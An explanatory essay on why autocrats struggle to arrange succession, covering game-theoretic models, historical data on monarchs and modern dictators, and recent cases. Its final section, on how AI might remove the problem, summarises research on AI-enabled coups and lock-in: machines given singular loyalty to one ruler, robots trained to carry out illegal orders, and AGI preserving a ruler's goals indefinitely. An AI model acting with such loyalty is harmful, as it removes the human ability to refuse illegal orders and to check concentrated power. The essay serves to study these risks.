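# The autocratic succession problem and whether AI could remove it

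## Why autocrats struggle to arrange their succession

The autocratic succession problem is the difficulty of passing on power in a state where free elections do not decide who rules. An autocrat is a ruler, whether a monarch or a dictator, whom free elections cannot remove. Every autocrat depends on an elite of officers, officials, party figures and relatives who carry out orders and supply force. The regime is the group that holds power, together with the rules it governs by. It can outlast any one leader, as the Soviet regime outlasted Lenin and Stalin.

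An autocrat who names an heir creates someone who gains from the autocrat's early death, but naming nobody leaves the elite unsure of their future and gives them less reason to stay loyal as the ruler ages. Political scientists and economists have studied this dilemma since the 1950s. Advanced AI has renewed interest in it, because a ruler served by loyal machines might escape it.

Egorov and Sonin (2024) call the succession problem "nearly unsolvable in a personalistic dictatorship" in *Authoritarian Institutions*, a survey of the economics of autocracy. In such a dictatorship, a single leader shares power with no strong party, junta or royal family. They treat succession as a problem of commitment, because an autocrat faces few constraints and so has trouble making promises that others will believe. Neither the ruler's promise to keep his chosen heir nor the heir's promise to wait is binding.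 Retiring is also risky, because an autocrat's successor may have great power over his fate, whereas a new democratic leader has little power over a predecessor's.

### The crown prince problem

In 1952, the political scientist John Herz named the first half of the dilemma the "crown-prince problem". Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) explain in *Delivering Stability* that a designated successor takes power if the ruler dies, and so has a motive to hasten the death. Designation also gives the heir more means to do so, because ambitious people attach themselves to the next ruler.

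In *Autocracy* (1987), the economist Gordon Tullock grants that a dictator probably hopes the country will run well after his death, but expects him to care more about not being murdered. Formally naming a successor, Tullock argues, gives that person strong motives for assassination and "reasonable security that he will get away with it", because once the ruler is dead, the heir commands the police and the courts that would otherwise punish the killing. *Successor's Dilemma* (Li, Yu and Zhang, 2015) takes this passage as its starting point.

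A weak heir is less of a threat to the ruler but is also less able to hold power after the ruler dies. Li and colleagues divide the succession struggle into two contests, one between ruler and heir before the ruler's death and one between the heir and the rest of the elite after it. In their model, the heir builds a following out of the ruler's own supporters, so every supporter the heir gains is one the ruler loses. The heir needs this following to survive the second contest, but it threatens the ruler in the first. They quote Lowell Dittmer, a scholar of Chinese politics, who observed that a favourite without his own base will perish when his patron does, but that the patron tends to see any attempt to build one as a betrayal. Mao Zedong brought down two designated successors, Liu Shaoqi and then Lin Biao. Li and colleagues conclude that a ruler will appoint a successor only when he can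 remove that person.

Naming an heir can also protect the ruler. Konrad and Mui (2017), in *The prince—or better no prince?*, model a contest for rule with several possible challengers. Appointment makes the prince a more dangerous rival, but it also gives him a stake in keeping other challengers from the throne. Whether it helps the ruler depends on which effect is larger. Most contemporary authoritarian rulers choose not to groom a successor, according to OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, which suggests that many judge the risk too great.

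### The coordination problem

An autocrat who names no heir avoids the problem of a crown prince but makes it harder for the elite to agree on a successor. Elite members support him largely because he rewards them, and the rewards stop when he dies. Kokkonen and Sundell assume that most of them would rather keep what they have than try to seize power, since the attempt may fail and the winner is likely to get rid of his rivals. They would therefore prefer to agree on a successor, but without a named heir they have no obvious candidate. Each must prepare for a struggle that perhaps none of them wants, knowing that the others are preparing too.

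Preparations for the succession start while the ruler is still alive. Rush (1962), in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*, wrote that the day of the succession crisis "casts a long shadow before". An old or sick ruler cannot credibly offer ten more years of favours in return for ten years of service, so supporters demand more for their loyalty just as the ruler has less to give. A coup may even become attractive as a way to settle the succession, because a successful coup leader gives the rest of the elite someone to rally around.

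Kokkonen and Sundell cite Montesquieu's observation that contenders have a far stronger motive to seek power when they expect prison or death if they lose than when the line of succession is clear. The Ottoman sultans' sons fought one another under this threat, and Mehmed III reportedly killed nineteen brothers.

Some rulers may still prefer to leave the succession uncertain. In a short draft model, *The problem of succession*, Taylor (2001) argues that a purely self-interested ruler will not name a successor, because he gains bargaining power by playing the candidates off against each other.

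### Policy drift

Even if an autocrat solves both problems and dies of natural causes, his successor may undo his work. This policy drift, a change of course under a successor, can happen even when the regime survives. Khrushchev denounced Stalin's rule within a few years of Stalin's death, while the Communist Party stayed in power. The change went further in Spain, where Francisco Franco named Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969. The prince promised to preserve the regime, but after Franco died in 1975 and could no longer enforce the promise, he helped turn the country into a democracy. Russell's *Power* (1938) suggests that drift may also have a systematic cause in the way successors rise. Founding a dictatorship takes quite different qualities from inheriting one, where intrigue and favour at court matter most, so Russell expected a dictatorship's character to change after its founder's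 death, though he allowed that modern propaganda might offset the tendency. Marginal Revolution's *Are autocratic successors less fierce?* (2005) lists the related hypothesis that tyrants fear fierce underlings and so leave milder ones behind. It also lists the hypothesis, which the economist Bryan Caplan attributes to Tullock, that hereditary monarchy does not select for love of power. Tullock expected less change in policy. In a passage from *Autocracy* quoted by the Future of Freedom Foundation, he wrote that the overthrow of a dictator usually brings another dictator, whose policies "will probably not be radically different". This may well be true of the ordinary business of government, but a successor can still abandon a goal the ruler particularly cared about, such as preserving a doctrine, while keeping the regime and most of its policies.

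### Why a son may wait when a brother would not

Tullock's answer to the dilemma was primogeniture, the rule that the eldest child, historically the eldest son, inherits power. Under this rule, the elite know in advance whom to support. The heir is also much younger than the ruler, which makes waiting worthwhile. Kokkonen and Sundell quote Tullock on this point: "The son is wise to simply wait for his father to die".

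Suppose that each year of rule is worth 1 to whoever rules and that nothing else counts. Everyone lives to 75, and the present ruler is 60, so he will die in 15 years. A coup succeeds with probability p, and a failed coup means death, worth 0. A son of 30 who waits will inherit at 45 and rule for 30 years. If he seizes power now, he will rule for 45 years, so attempting a coup is worth 45p to him. A brother of 55 who waits will inherit at 70 and rule for 5 years, while attempting a coup is worth 20p to him.

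| Heir | Value of waiting | Value of a coup | Strikes if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son, aged 30 | 30 | 45p | 0.67 |
| Brother, aged 55 | 5 | 20p | 0.25 |

If a coup has an even chance of success, the son can expect 30 years in power by waiting and 22.5 by striking, so he waits. The brother can expect 5 years by waiting and 10 by striking, so he strikes. In general, an heir with n years to live, under a ruler with m years to live, strikes when the coup's chance of success, p, exceeds 1 − m/n. This threshold is higher when the heir has longer to live or the ruler is closer to death. Ten years later, with the ruler at 70 and the son at 40, the son would need a chance of success above 0.86.

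The example may make the son look too patient, because it values a year of rule in the distant future as much as a year now. If both heirs discount the future at 5 percent a year, the thresholds fall to about 0.42 for the son and 0.17 for the brother, so at even odds the son strikes too. The example also ignores the value of a prince's comfortable life, which a failed coup would also end, and this makes both heirs look more willing to strike than they may be. Both changes affect the exact thresholds more than the comparison between son and brother. Primogeniture picks the less dangerous heir, but he may still attempt a coup.

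The son's choice also depends on how likely he is to remain the heir. Suppose he has only a 70 percent chance of keeping his place until his father dies, and gets nothing if he loses it. Waiting is now worth 0.7 × 30, or 21 years, which is less than the 22.5 he expects from a coup at even odds, so he attempts the coup. At those odds, waiting is better only if he has more than a 75 percent chance of inheriting. Counting disinheritance as zero is plausible. Zhou (2021), in *Last step to the throne*, identifies 27 crown princes in Chinese history since 221 BC who lost their titles, 21 of whom were executed by the monarch who had demoted them or by the next one. A powerful heir has little reason to feel safer. In a passage that Econlib (2009) reproduces, Tullock reasoned that a dictator knows his immediate inferiors as well as anyone does, so a subordinate who seems able to overthrow him is probably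 about to be removed.

This is a reason to make the rule of inheritance hard to change, as well as to choose a young heir. Medieval Europe also had other succession rules. Under election, the leading men picked a king, usually from one royal family. Kokkonen and Sundell point out that the king then had no crown prince to fear, but the elite still did not know who would come next. Under agnatic seniority, the throne went to the ruler's eldest brother and passed through the brothers before reaching the next generation. Everyone knew who the heir was, but he was typically only a little younger than the king and could not wait long for the throne. Letting the king appoint his heir did little to reduce uncertainty, because kings put off the choice or changed their minds.

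Each of these rules had advantages. Election and seniority were better at supplying an adult who could command an army, which a kingdom at risk of invasion needed. Primogeniture could put a child or an incompetent on the throne, but Rousseau thought people had accepted that risk to avoid disputes over the choice of good kings. Besley and Reynal-Querol, in *The logic of hereditary rule*, read Tullock's argument as being about the elite as much as the ruler, since hereditary succession protects the elite from power struggles in which they could lose everything. Kokkonen and Sundell tested the argument against the reigns of European monarchs and found support for it.

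### When to name an heir

The son in the example makes one decision, but real heirs may live beside a ruler for decades, and the danger each poses to the other changes over that time. Zhou models the relationship as a game over many periods. The heir's power relative to the ruler's, S, ranges from 0 to 1, and a coup succeeds with probability S. If the ruler dies naturally, the heir takes the throne with probability S + w (capped at 1), where w is the protection that law or custom gives the succession. In each period, the heir chooses how hard to build up his power and whether to attempt a coup. If he doesn't attempt one, the ruler decides whether to strip him of the title. The ruler's chance of dying rises over time.

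A healthy ruler has many years of power to lose, and so removes an heir whose power passes a certain limit. As death approaches, the ruler has almost nothing to gain from removing the heir and would lose the chance of an orderly handover, so past some point the ruler stops considering it.

If the ruler stays healthy for long enough, three phases follow. In the first, which Zhou calls the honeymoon, the heir is too weak to be a threat and gathers power as fast as he can. In the second, ruler and heir suspect each other. The heir is now strong enough to worry the ruler but not to beat him, and his best course is to keep a low profile. This may not be enough, because elites gather around the next ruler whether or not he courts them, so his power grows even when he tries to hold it down. If the ruler remains in good health, the heir eventually nears the limit and must prepare for a fight. He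 may strike before he is ready, out of fear that the ruler will act first. In the last phase, the ruler is close to death, their interests coincide, and the risk of conflict falls towards zero.

Even an heir with modest aims may therefore attack to save himself. The model also implies that a ruler's good health makes conflict with the heir more likely, because it prolongs the middle phase. Zhou shows that the relationship cannot last indefinitely, because the heir's power rises by at least a fixed amount each period and must eventually match the ruler's.

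A ruler who names an heir too early gives him time to become dangerous, but one who waits too long risks dying without an heir, which could cause chaos. The best time to name him therefore lies between an earliest and a latest date, and both dates are later if the candidate is already powerful or can gain power quickly. If the candidate could win a coup at once, the ruler should name him only when close to death.

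Zhou's results complicate the case for fixed rules of succession. Legal protection makes the heir more secure and so less inclined to strike, which is consistent with the example of the disinherited son. Zhou's Chinese cases also fit this, though the numbers are small. Custom favoured heirs whose mother was the empress, and conflict followed the appointment of 4 of these 46 heirs (9 percent), compared with about 20 percent of other heirs. But a fixed order also stops the ruler from choosing when to appoint an heir. If it gives a healthy ruler an heir who already has a following, conflict may begin immediately, with no honeymoon.

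Succession by seniority proved hard to arrange in Saudi Arabia, where the throne passed among the sons of the kingdom's founder. King Abdullah tried to settle the order further ahead by naming Muqrin deputy crown prince, next in line after the crown prince, Salman. Salman became king in 2015 and soon removed Muqrin. Two years later he replaced the next crown prince with his own son, Mohammed bin Salman, then 31. In Zhou's model, conflict is more likely under seniority than under primogeniture because brothers tend to have built up power of their own by the time they become heirs, whereas young sons have not. The model therefore supports Tullock's preference for primogeniture, though for a somewhat different reason.

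### Able ministers and changing sides

People who are not heirs can pose the same danger. In Egorov and Sonin's earlier model, *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), a ruler chooses a minister, and an enemy may later try to win that minister over. An able minister can tell a strong plot from a weak one, so he can betray the ruler when the plot is likely to succeed. A less able minister cannot, so treason is riskier for him and he is more likely to stay loyal. A ruler who feels insecure may therefore choose mediocre ministers on purpose, even though able ones would be more useful.

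A ruler who protects himself in this way will have few capable candidates to succeed him. In their later survey, Egorov and Sonin write that dictators end up, almost as a rule, surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. They see an institutionalised ruling party as the main remedy, because a party that controls promotion and replacement eases both the commitment problem and the loyalty problem for the leader. They also warn against treating a two-player game as a description of an actual dictatorship. The models help isolate a motive, but they cannot measure how often it decides events.

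All of this work assumes that the ruler depends on people who can change sides. Kokkonen and Sundell trace this dependence to the size of the state. Once the state outgrows what the ruler's own household can manage, he must hand power to lords, generals or ministers, who can use it to depose him. In Konrad and Skaperdas's *Succession Rules and Leadership Rents* (2005), the same dependence means that leaders pay followers partly for doing their jobs and partly for not overthrowing them. In the example of the son and the brother, p is above zero only because some guards, officers or officials might follow the heir in a coup. If none of them could, even the brother of 55 would wait, but the elite would still need to know whom to obey once the ruler died, and the new ruler would still be free to change course.

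## What the record of real successions shows

Medieval kingdoms often fixed their succession rules in law and sometimes changed them, so Tullock's case for primogeniture can be tested against what happened to their kings. Kokkonen and Sundell collected data on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic rivals murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. Depositions by foreign enemies did not count.

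| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

These shares could be misleading, because murders of kings became rarer during the same centuries that primogeniture spread. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore estimated the hazard of deposition, the chance per year that a monarch lost the throne to domestic rivals, allowing for the trend over time. The hazard was 75 percent lower under primogeniture than under election, and still 63 percent lower after they allowed for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. In their strictest test, it was 66 percent lower. That test compared each state only with itself, so the result depended on the 12 states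 that changed their succession rule.

In the same test, the hazard under agnatic seniority was 2.6 times the hazard under election, although the comparison across states showed no clear difference between the two after controls. Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that an heir of the ruler's own age is more dangerous to him than no heir. They also found that monarchs succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to have been deposed as monarchs succeeded by sons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a brother who overthrows the king may take the throne himself, so a deposition can cause a brother's succession as well as result from the prospect of one.

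The main doubt about the study is whether primogeniture caused the difference, since perhaps only strong kings could impose it. Comparing the same state under different rules does not fully remove this problem, because a king might change the rule just when his power has grown. Kokkonen and Sundell also counted a new succession law only if at least one successor took the throne under it and kept it for a year, so the data leave out reforms that failed at the first attempt. This probably makes primogeniture look somewhat safer than it was, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap as wide as that between 16 and 49 percent.

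Primogeniture was less helpful against foreign enemies. At first it made monarchs more likely to lose their thrones to them, perhaps because it produced inexperienced commanders, and it took two or three centuries to become an advantage. The modern evidence is thin but also suggests that primogeniture protects monarchs. Among nine modern absolute monarchies, the three with primogeniture (Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco) had no depositions, while each of the other six had at least one.

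### Sons, parties and vice presidents

Few modern autocrats can rely on a law of inheritance. In *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes*, Meng (2017) found that hereditary successions were "incredibly rare" in a global dataset of successions from 1946 to 2015.

Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, asked when the elite will accept a ruler's son as successor. He studied 258 non-monarchical autocrats since the Second World War who held power for at least three years, and identified 22 cases in which a hereditary succession was possible. The outcome depended mostly on whether the ruler had come before the ruling party or had risen through it. Where the ruler came first, five of seven groomed a son, and all five sons took office. Where the party came first, rulers installed sons in only three of fifteen cases. This distinction accounts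 for 17 of the 22 outcomes. An elite that has already chosen a leader through a party can do so again, whereas one that has never made such a choice may accept the son to avoid a fight.

Brownlee left out heirs whose fathers fell before the question of succession arose. Nicu Ceaușescu in Romania and Qusay Hussein in Iraq were both expected to inherit power, but a revolution and an invasion removed their fathers first. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of whom elites accept, but a ruler cannot use the resulting figures to judge how likely his plan is to succeed. A plan to hand power to a relative may also provoke resistance. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, note that many observers trace the elite unrest behind Hosni Mubarak's fall in Egypt to his wish to hand power to his son Gamal. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe after he appeared to be preparing his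 wife, Grace, to succeed him.

Meng thinks that constitutions matter more than families or parties. In 47 African countries between 1960 and 2005, regimes with a written succession rule and a clearly designated successor were more likely to pass through several changes of leader, whether or not they had a long-standing ruling party. Meng's *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021) adds that the rule works best when it names the vice president, whose resources deter other factions from contesting the handover, and that naming someone without a power base achieves little. Frantz and Stein, in *Countering Coups*, likewise find that succession rules make coup attempts less likely. They argue that some elites do better by waiting their turn than by plotting, which leaves plotters with fewer allies.

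This seems to contradict the crown prince problem, since a vice president with money and followers is the kind of heir a ruler should fear. Part of the explanation may be that rulers adopt such rules only when they feel safe. If they also appoint only successors they can remove, as in Li and colleagues' model, the most dangerous potential heirs never get the post. Frantz and Stein tried to account for the ruler's security by using instrumental variables, a statistical method for isolating differences in succession rules that do not stem from it. Their result held, which suggests that the rules have some effect of their own.

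Paul Biya, who has been president of Cameroon since 1982, long avoided identifying a successor. In April 2026, parliament restored the office of vice president and made its holder the successor if the president dies, resigns or is permanently incapacitated. The president appoints the vice president and can dismiss him, as African Law Matters explains in *Cameroon’s New Vice Presidency*. The power to dismiss his heir protects the president, but it also leaves the elite unsure whether the current heir will still be in place when the president dies.

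### When autocrats die in office

An autocrat's death rarely brings down his regime, though it often should if succession is as hard as the theory implies. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examined all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, and compared these deaths with other ways autocrats lost power, such as coups, revolts and term limits. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz summarised the results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die*.

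| Outcome | After a natural death | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact after five years | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of exit | 6% | 32% |
| Democracy, where the regime fell | 30% | 46% |

The chance that democracy had replaced the regime by the following year was about 4 percent after a natural death and about 26 percent after other exits. These figures combine the first and last rows.

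*Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, another article by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, republished on the site Madan, reports that the regime survived in 92 percent of cases. It also counts 79 deaths, but from 1946 to 2014, and it sets no time limit for counting a collapse. The difference between 87 and 92 percent is about four regimes. A shorter time limit could explain it, but the article gives too little detail to tell.

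Uzbekistan is a typical case. Islam Karimov died in September 2016 after ruling since independence. The constitution gave interim power to the chairman of the Senate, but the elite passed it to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, without visible conflict. They could evidently agree on a successor without following the written rule. Exceptions include Guinea, where the army seized power after Sékou Touré died in 1984 and again after Lansana Conté died in 2008. Trouble can also come too late to be counted in these figures. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz trace Ivory Coast's civil war partly to the nationalism that followed Félix Houphouët-Boigny's death nine years earlier.

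Personalist regimes did worse than others, as the theory predicts. When the leader died, 22 percent of highly personalised regimes collapsed, compared with 6 percent of those with stronger institutions. Only about ten regimes in the sample fell within a year, so a few different outcomes would change these percentages considerably. Still, nearly four in five highly personalised regimes survived the leader's death, which is more than one might expect if succession is the "nearly unsolvable" problem Egorov and Sonin describe.

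### Why secure rulers distort the comparison

Autocrats who die in office are unrepresentative of autocrats in general. They had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways. A ruler who lasts that long has usually defeated his rivals and gathered an elite with much to lose from disorder. A university press release, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), gives the study's explanation: "dying dictators leave behind a set of players who support the status quo". These people then have good reason to agree on a successor.

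An invented example shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose that 50 autocrats lead secure regimes, which survive a change of leader 90 percent of the time, and 50 lead shaky ones, which survive 40 percent of the time. Suppose also that 80 percent of the secure rulers die in office, but only 10 percent of the others do. Of the 45 rulers who die in office, 40 led secure regimes, so 84 percent of their regimes survive. Only 10 of the 55 rulers who leave in other ways led secure regimes, so 49 percent of theirs survive. The gap is 35 points, even though the way a ruler leaves has no effect on his regime's survival in this example.

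The real comparison is also partly circular. When a revolution overthrows a regime, the ruler loses office because the regime has fallen, so some of the cases behind the 57 percent failure rate after other exits are failures by definition.

Much of the damage the theory predicts also comes before the ruler's death, and the 79 cases exclude rulers whose heir or elite overthrew them. Kokkonen and Sundell cite the political scientist Milan Svolik's finding that most autocrats who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so in ways the constitution did not provide for, and that insiders brought about more than two-thirds of these irregular exits. Many of these coups had nothing to do with succession, but some of the worst succession failures are probably among them. The 87 percent figure therefore shows that regimes usually survive the death of a ruler who was never overthrown, not that succession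 is easy to arrange.

Two studies come closer to isolating the effect of a ruler's death. In 2009, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed, using cases from 1875 to 2004. Whether an attempt succeeds is largely a matter of luck, so the two groups of countries should otherwise be similar. A transition to democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. This is compatible with the finding that most regimes survive, because a death may make change more likely and still leave most regimes standing. The two pairs of researchers also make different comparisons. Jones and Olken compare rulers who died with rulers who stayed in power, whereas Kendall-Taylor and Frantz compare rulers who died with rulers who lost power in other ways. Assassination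 is sudden, while an old ruler's illness gives the elite time to prepare, so a natural death may well have a smaller effect.

Kokkonen and Sundell (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, studied 28 states over 800 years. They could isolate the effect of succession by looking at kings who died naturally, because the timing of those deaths is largely independent of politics. They found that successions, including those after natural deaths, substantially increased the risk of civil war, and that primogeniture reduced this danger. Modern states have stronger administrations than medieval ones and often have parties, so the size of the effect may be different today.

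### Iran after Ali Khamenei

Israeli and US airstrikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, on 28 February 2026. His son Mojtaba replaced him about a week later. By July Mojtaba had still not appeared in public, as Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, and he had sent no written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. He was still supreme leader in December. *Why Tehran Is Suddenly Building Mojtaba Khamenei's Religious Credentials* (Oghbai, 2026), an article for an Iranian opposition group, describes clerics still trying to establish his standing.

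The regime thus survived the violent death, during a war, of a man who had ruled for 36 years. Jones and Olken's result suggests a somewhat higher chance of democracy after such a killing, but one case cannot confirm or refute a difference of only 13 points. The war may have given the elite another reason to stay together.

It is less clear that power passed from father to son. Mojtaba had never held a government post, though observers believed he was second-in-command in his father's office. *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026) cites former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures who think the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's most powerful military force, may now dominate key decisions. If they are right, Mojtaba is useful to the elite mainly as someone they can all publicly support. Tullock's argument for heredity would then hold for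 the elite, but the ruler's family would have kept the title and lost much of the power.

### How long-serving autocrats leave

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's later study covers 181 leaders of 123 authoritarian regimes between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies. Of those who had ruled for 20 years or more, 31 percent died in office, 24 percent fell to revolts and 10 percent to coups. Deaths in office made up 40 percent of exits among long-serving personalist leaders and 50 percent among those who were also 65 or older.

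The year after a long-serving leader left office for any reason, the same regime was still in power in only 45 percent of cases. A new autocracy had replaced it in 31 percent and a democracy in 24 percent. The period and sample differ from the earlier study's, but the contrast with 87 percent suggests that a regime's survival depends heavily on whether the ruler stays in power until he dies.

A ruler might try to avoid the risk by handing over power while he is still strong enough to supervise his successor. Nursultan Nazarbayev tried this in Kazakhstan. In March 2019, after 29 years in power, he resigned as president in favour of Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the speaker of the upper house of parliament, who won a snap election that June. Nazarbayev remained chairman of the Security Council and kept so much influence that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz code him as the country's actual leader for the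 next three years.

In January 2022, a rise in fuel prices set off mass protests. Tokayev used the crisis to force Nazarbayev off the Security Council and arrested powerful allies of his, including the intelligence chief, Karim Massimov. Members of the elite hurried to declare their loyalty to Tokayev, and Nazarbayev's family lost much of its wealth and status. Observers had speculated that Vladimir Putin saw the Kazakh handover as a model for his own. The handover failed Nazarbayev because nothing held Tokayev to the arrangement once he was strong enough to break it. The regime survived, so a dataset of regimes would record the episode as continuity.

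### How much ageing limits a reign

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated how long autocrats would rule if they did not age. He described the result in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Using data on political leaders, he fitted a Cox model, the kind of survival model that Kokkonen and Sundell used for kings, to measure how age affects the chance of losing power. When he removed the effect of age, the average time in power rose by only about four years, from about 12, because most autocrats lose power to the people around them long before they would die of old age.

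If a ruler's chance of leaving power were the same every year, an average of 12 years in power would imply a chance of about 8.3 percent a year, and an average of 16 years about 6.3 percent. At the lower rate, only about 4 percent of rulers who never aged would last 50 years. The economist Bryan Caplan had said on the same podcast that an unageing Stalin would have had an 80 percent chance of still ruling Russia in 2018. Stalin died in 1953, so Caplan's estimate implies a chance of leaving power of about a third of 1 percent a year, roughly one-eighteenth of the 6.3 percent rate.

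Stalin was not an average autocrat, though, and the hazard changes over a ruler's tenure. Sandberg found that it starts high, falls as the ruler gets rid of competitors, and later rises slowly, partly because of age. An average over all autocrats includes many who fall within a few years and would gain nothing from a longer life. Ageing matters far more to rulers who survive this early period. Among personalist leaders aged 65 or older who had ruled for at least 20 years, half of all exits were deaths in office. If the hazards were constant and independent, removing natural death would double such a ruler's expected remaining time in power.

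They are unlikely to be independent, because an heir has nothing to wait for if the ruler will never die. Sandberg remarks that the people around a dictator may eventually tire of waiting. But supporters of an unageing ruler would not need to prepare for a struggle after his death. The four-year estimate leaves out both effects, so it may be too high or too low. Sandberg presented it as the result of a small model he had been "playing around with", and it deserves less weight than the published studies.

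### Surviving regimes and changing policies

Most of these modern figures measure whether a regime survived. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz used the dataset introduced in *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014). It counts a regime as persisting when someone from the existing leadership group replaces the leader, regardless of what the new leader does with power. The successions after the deaths of Stalin and Mao therefore both count as continuity, although *A Hard Act to Follow* (Torigian 2023) notes that they brought more reform-minded leaders to power.

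Kendall-Taylor and Frantz track only one policy, repression, across changes of leader. Repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, most of all after a personalist ruler who had held power for 20 years or more. They suggest this may partly be a return to normal, because repression usually rises towards the end of a long reign. It can also rise again later. In the Soviet Union, Khrushchev liberalised, Brezhnev reversed this, and Gorbachev liberalised again. A study of only the first five years after Stalin would have missed Brezhnev's reversal.

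Policy does not always change even when the successor wants it to. Bashar al-Assad inherited power in Syria in 2000 and began to release political prisoners and loosen controls on the press. According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, influential figures from his father's regime blocked many of these reforms. In Iran, Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026), an AFP report, found that Mojtaba's written messages repeat the confrontational ideology of his father, Ali Khamenei. But if the Revolutionary Guards now make the main decisions, these messages are weak evidence that his father's priorities still guide those decisions.

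## How AI might remove the problem

Policy drift can be good, since some very brutal regimes soften when their leader dies. Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asked whether a totalitarian regime, one that demands the population's complete submission to the state, could avoid this and last indefinitely. Hitler's Germany fell to military defeat in less than thirteen years, but the Soviet Union and China changed largely from within. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets. In *What the Future Holds*, a summary of the chapter, Caplan concludes that "succession is the key to longevity". He therefore considers the great technological danger to be "anything that helps solve the problem of succession", and the great political danger to be movement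 towards a world government.

The two dangers are connected. To keep up with freer rivals, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to the outside world, and what they see there weakens their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not need to expose its future leaders in this way.

Caplan's argument is about what successors do with power, so it is compatible with Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's finding that most regimes outlive their rulers. But softening is only a tendency, and North Korea has passed from father to son to grandson without a comparable change. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan calls China "amazingly lucky" to have got Deng instead of a second Maoist fanatic. A ruler who wants his doctrine to survive him cannot be sure his successor will be a Kim rather than a Deng, so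 he has a reason to look for something more reliable than a human heir.

AI might help an autocrat by replacing the people who could betray him, by pursuing his goals after his death, or by keeping him or a copy of him alive.

### Replacing the elite with loyal machines

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need other people, including soldiers, who can refuse to fire, and officials, who can ignore or leak orders. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of both, and its builders could give it singular loyalty, meaning that it obeys one person or small group above any law or institution. The paper considers systems that surpass top human experts in strategy, weapons design and cyber-attack, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It estimates that a leading company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030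 if such systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain.

Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to drive this change. In one of their scenarios, a head of state insists during a crisis that new military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders without specifying which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out illegal orders. Most of the report concerns coups in democracies, but they note that an autocrat already in office could use similar methods to consolidate power. Once in control, a ruler could replace even his closest allies with machines.

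This would greatly reduce the crown prince problem. Suppose that AI guards cut the chance of a successful coup, p, to 0.1 in the example of the son and the brother. A coup is then worth 4.5 years of rule to the son and 2 to the brother, while waiting is still worth 30 and 5, so neither strikes, even if they discount the future at 5 percent a year. Without discounting, only an heir who expected to outlive this 60-year-old ruler by less than about 20 months would do better by striking.

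But loyal guards also make it safer for the ruler to discard an heir, and an heir who expects this has less reason to wait. Even with p at 0.1, the brother strikes if he thinks his chance of inheriting is below 40 percent, and the son if he thinks his is below 15 percent. The danger is much smaller than before, but a frightened heir might still strike. Loyal AI would also ease the trade-off between loyalty and competence, because the ruler could have competent ministers whom no enemy could win over.

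Policy drift might get worse, because a successor who inherited a staff of obedient machines would face no old guard like the one that blocked many of Bashar al-Assad's reforms in Syria. The coordination problem would also remain unless the ruler had decided whom the machines should obey after his death.

Davidson and colleagues discuss how someone might seize power, but not how he might pass it on. They give indefinite rule a single sentence, suggesting that coup leaders could use AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. They cite *AGI and Lock-in*, an earlier report whose lead author was Finnveden. They add that leaders who controlled only one state might not achieve this, because other countries could intervene, although states might make permanent treaties not to interfere with one another.

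They recommend that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that large operations require the approval of several officials. These safeguards would in effect keep a leader dependent on people who can refuse. But they designed the safeguards for democracies, and an autocrat would have little reason to adopt them.

### AI that carries on the ruler's goals

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) discuss the succession problem directly, but mainly as a problem of policy drift. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that a dominant power with AGI could cause lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the future, such as who rules or by what values, is very unlikely to change.

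The ruler would first need to record his goals in enough detail to settle questions he never considered. Written instructions are not detailed enough for this. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would have thought of technologies they never knew. An AGI could question the ruler at length about difficult cases and store a large amount of information to help predict his answers to new questions. A whole-brain emulation, a working simulation of his brain on a computer, would preserve even more information.

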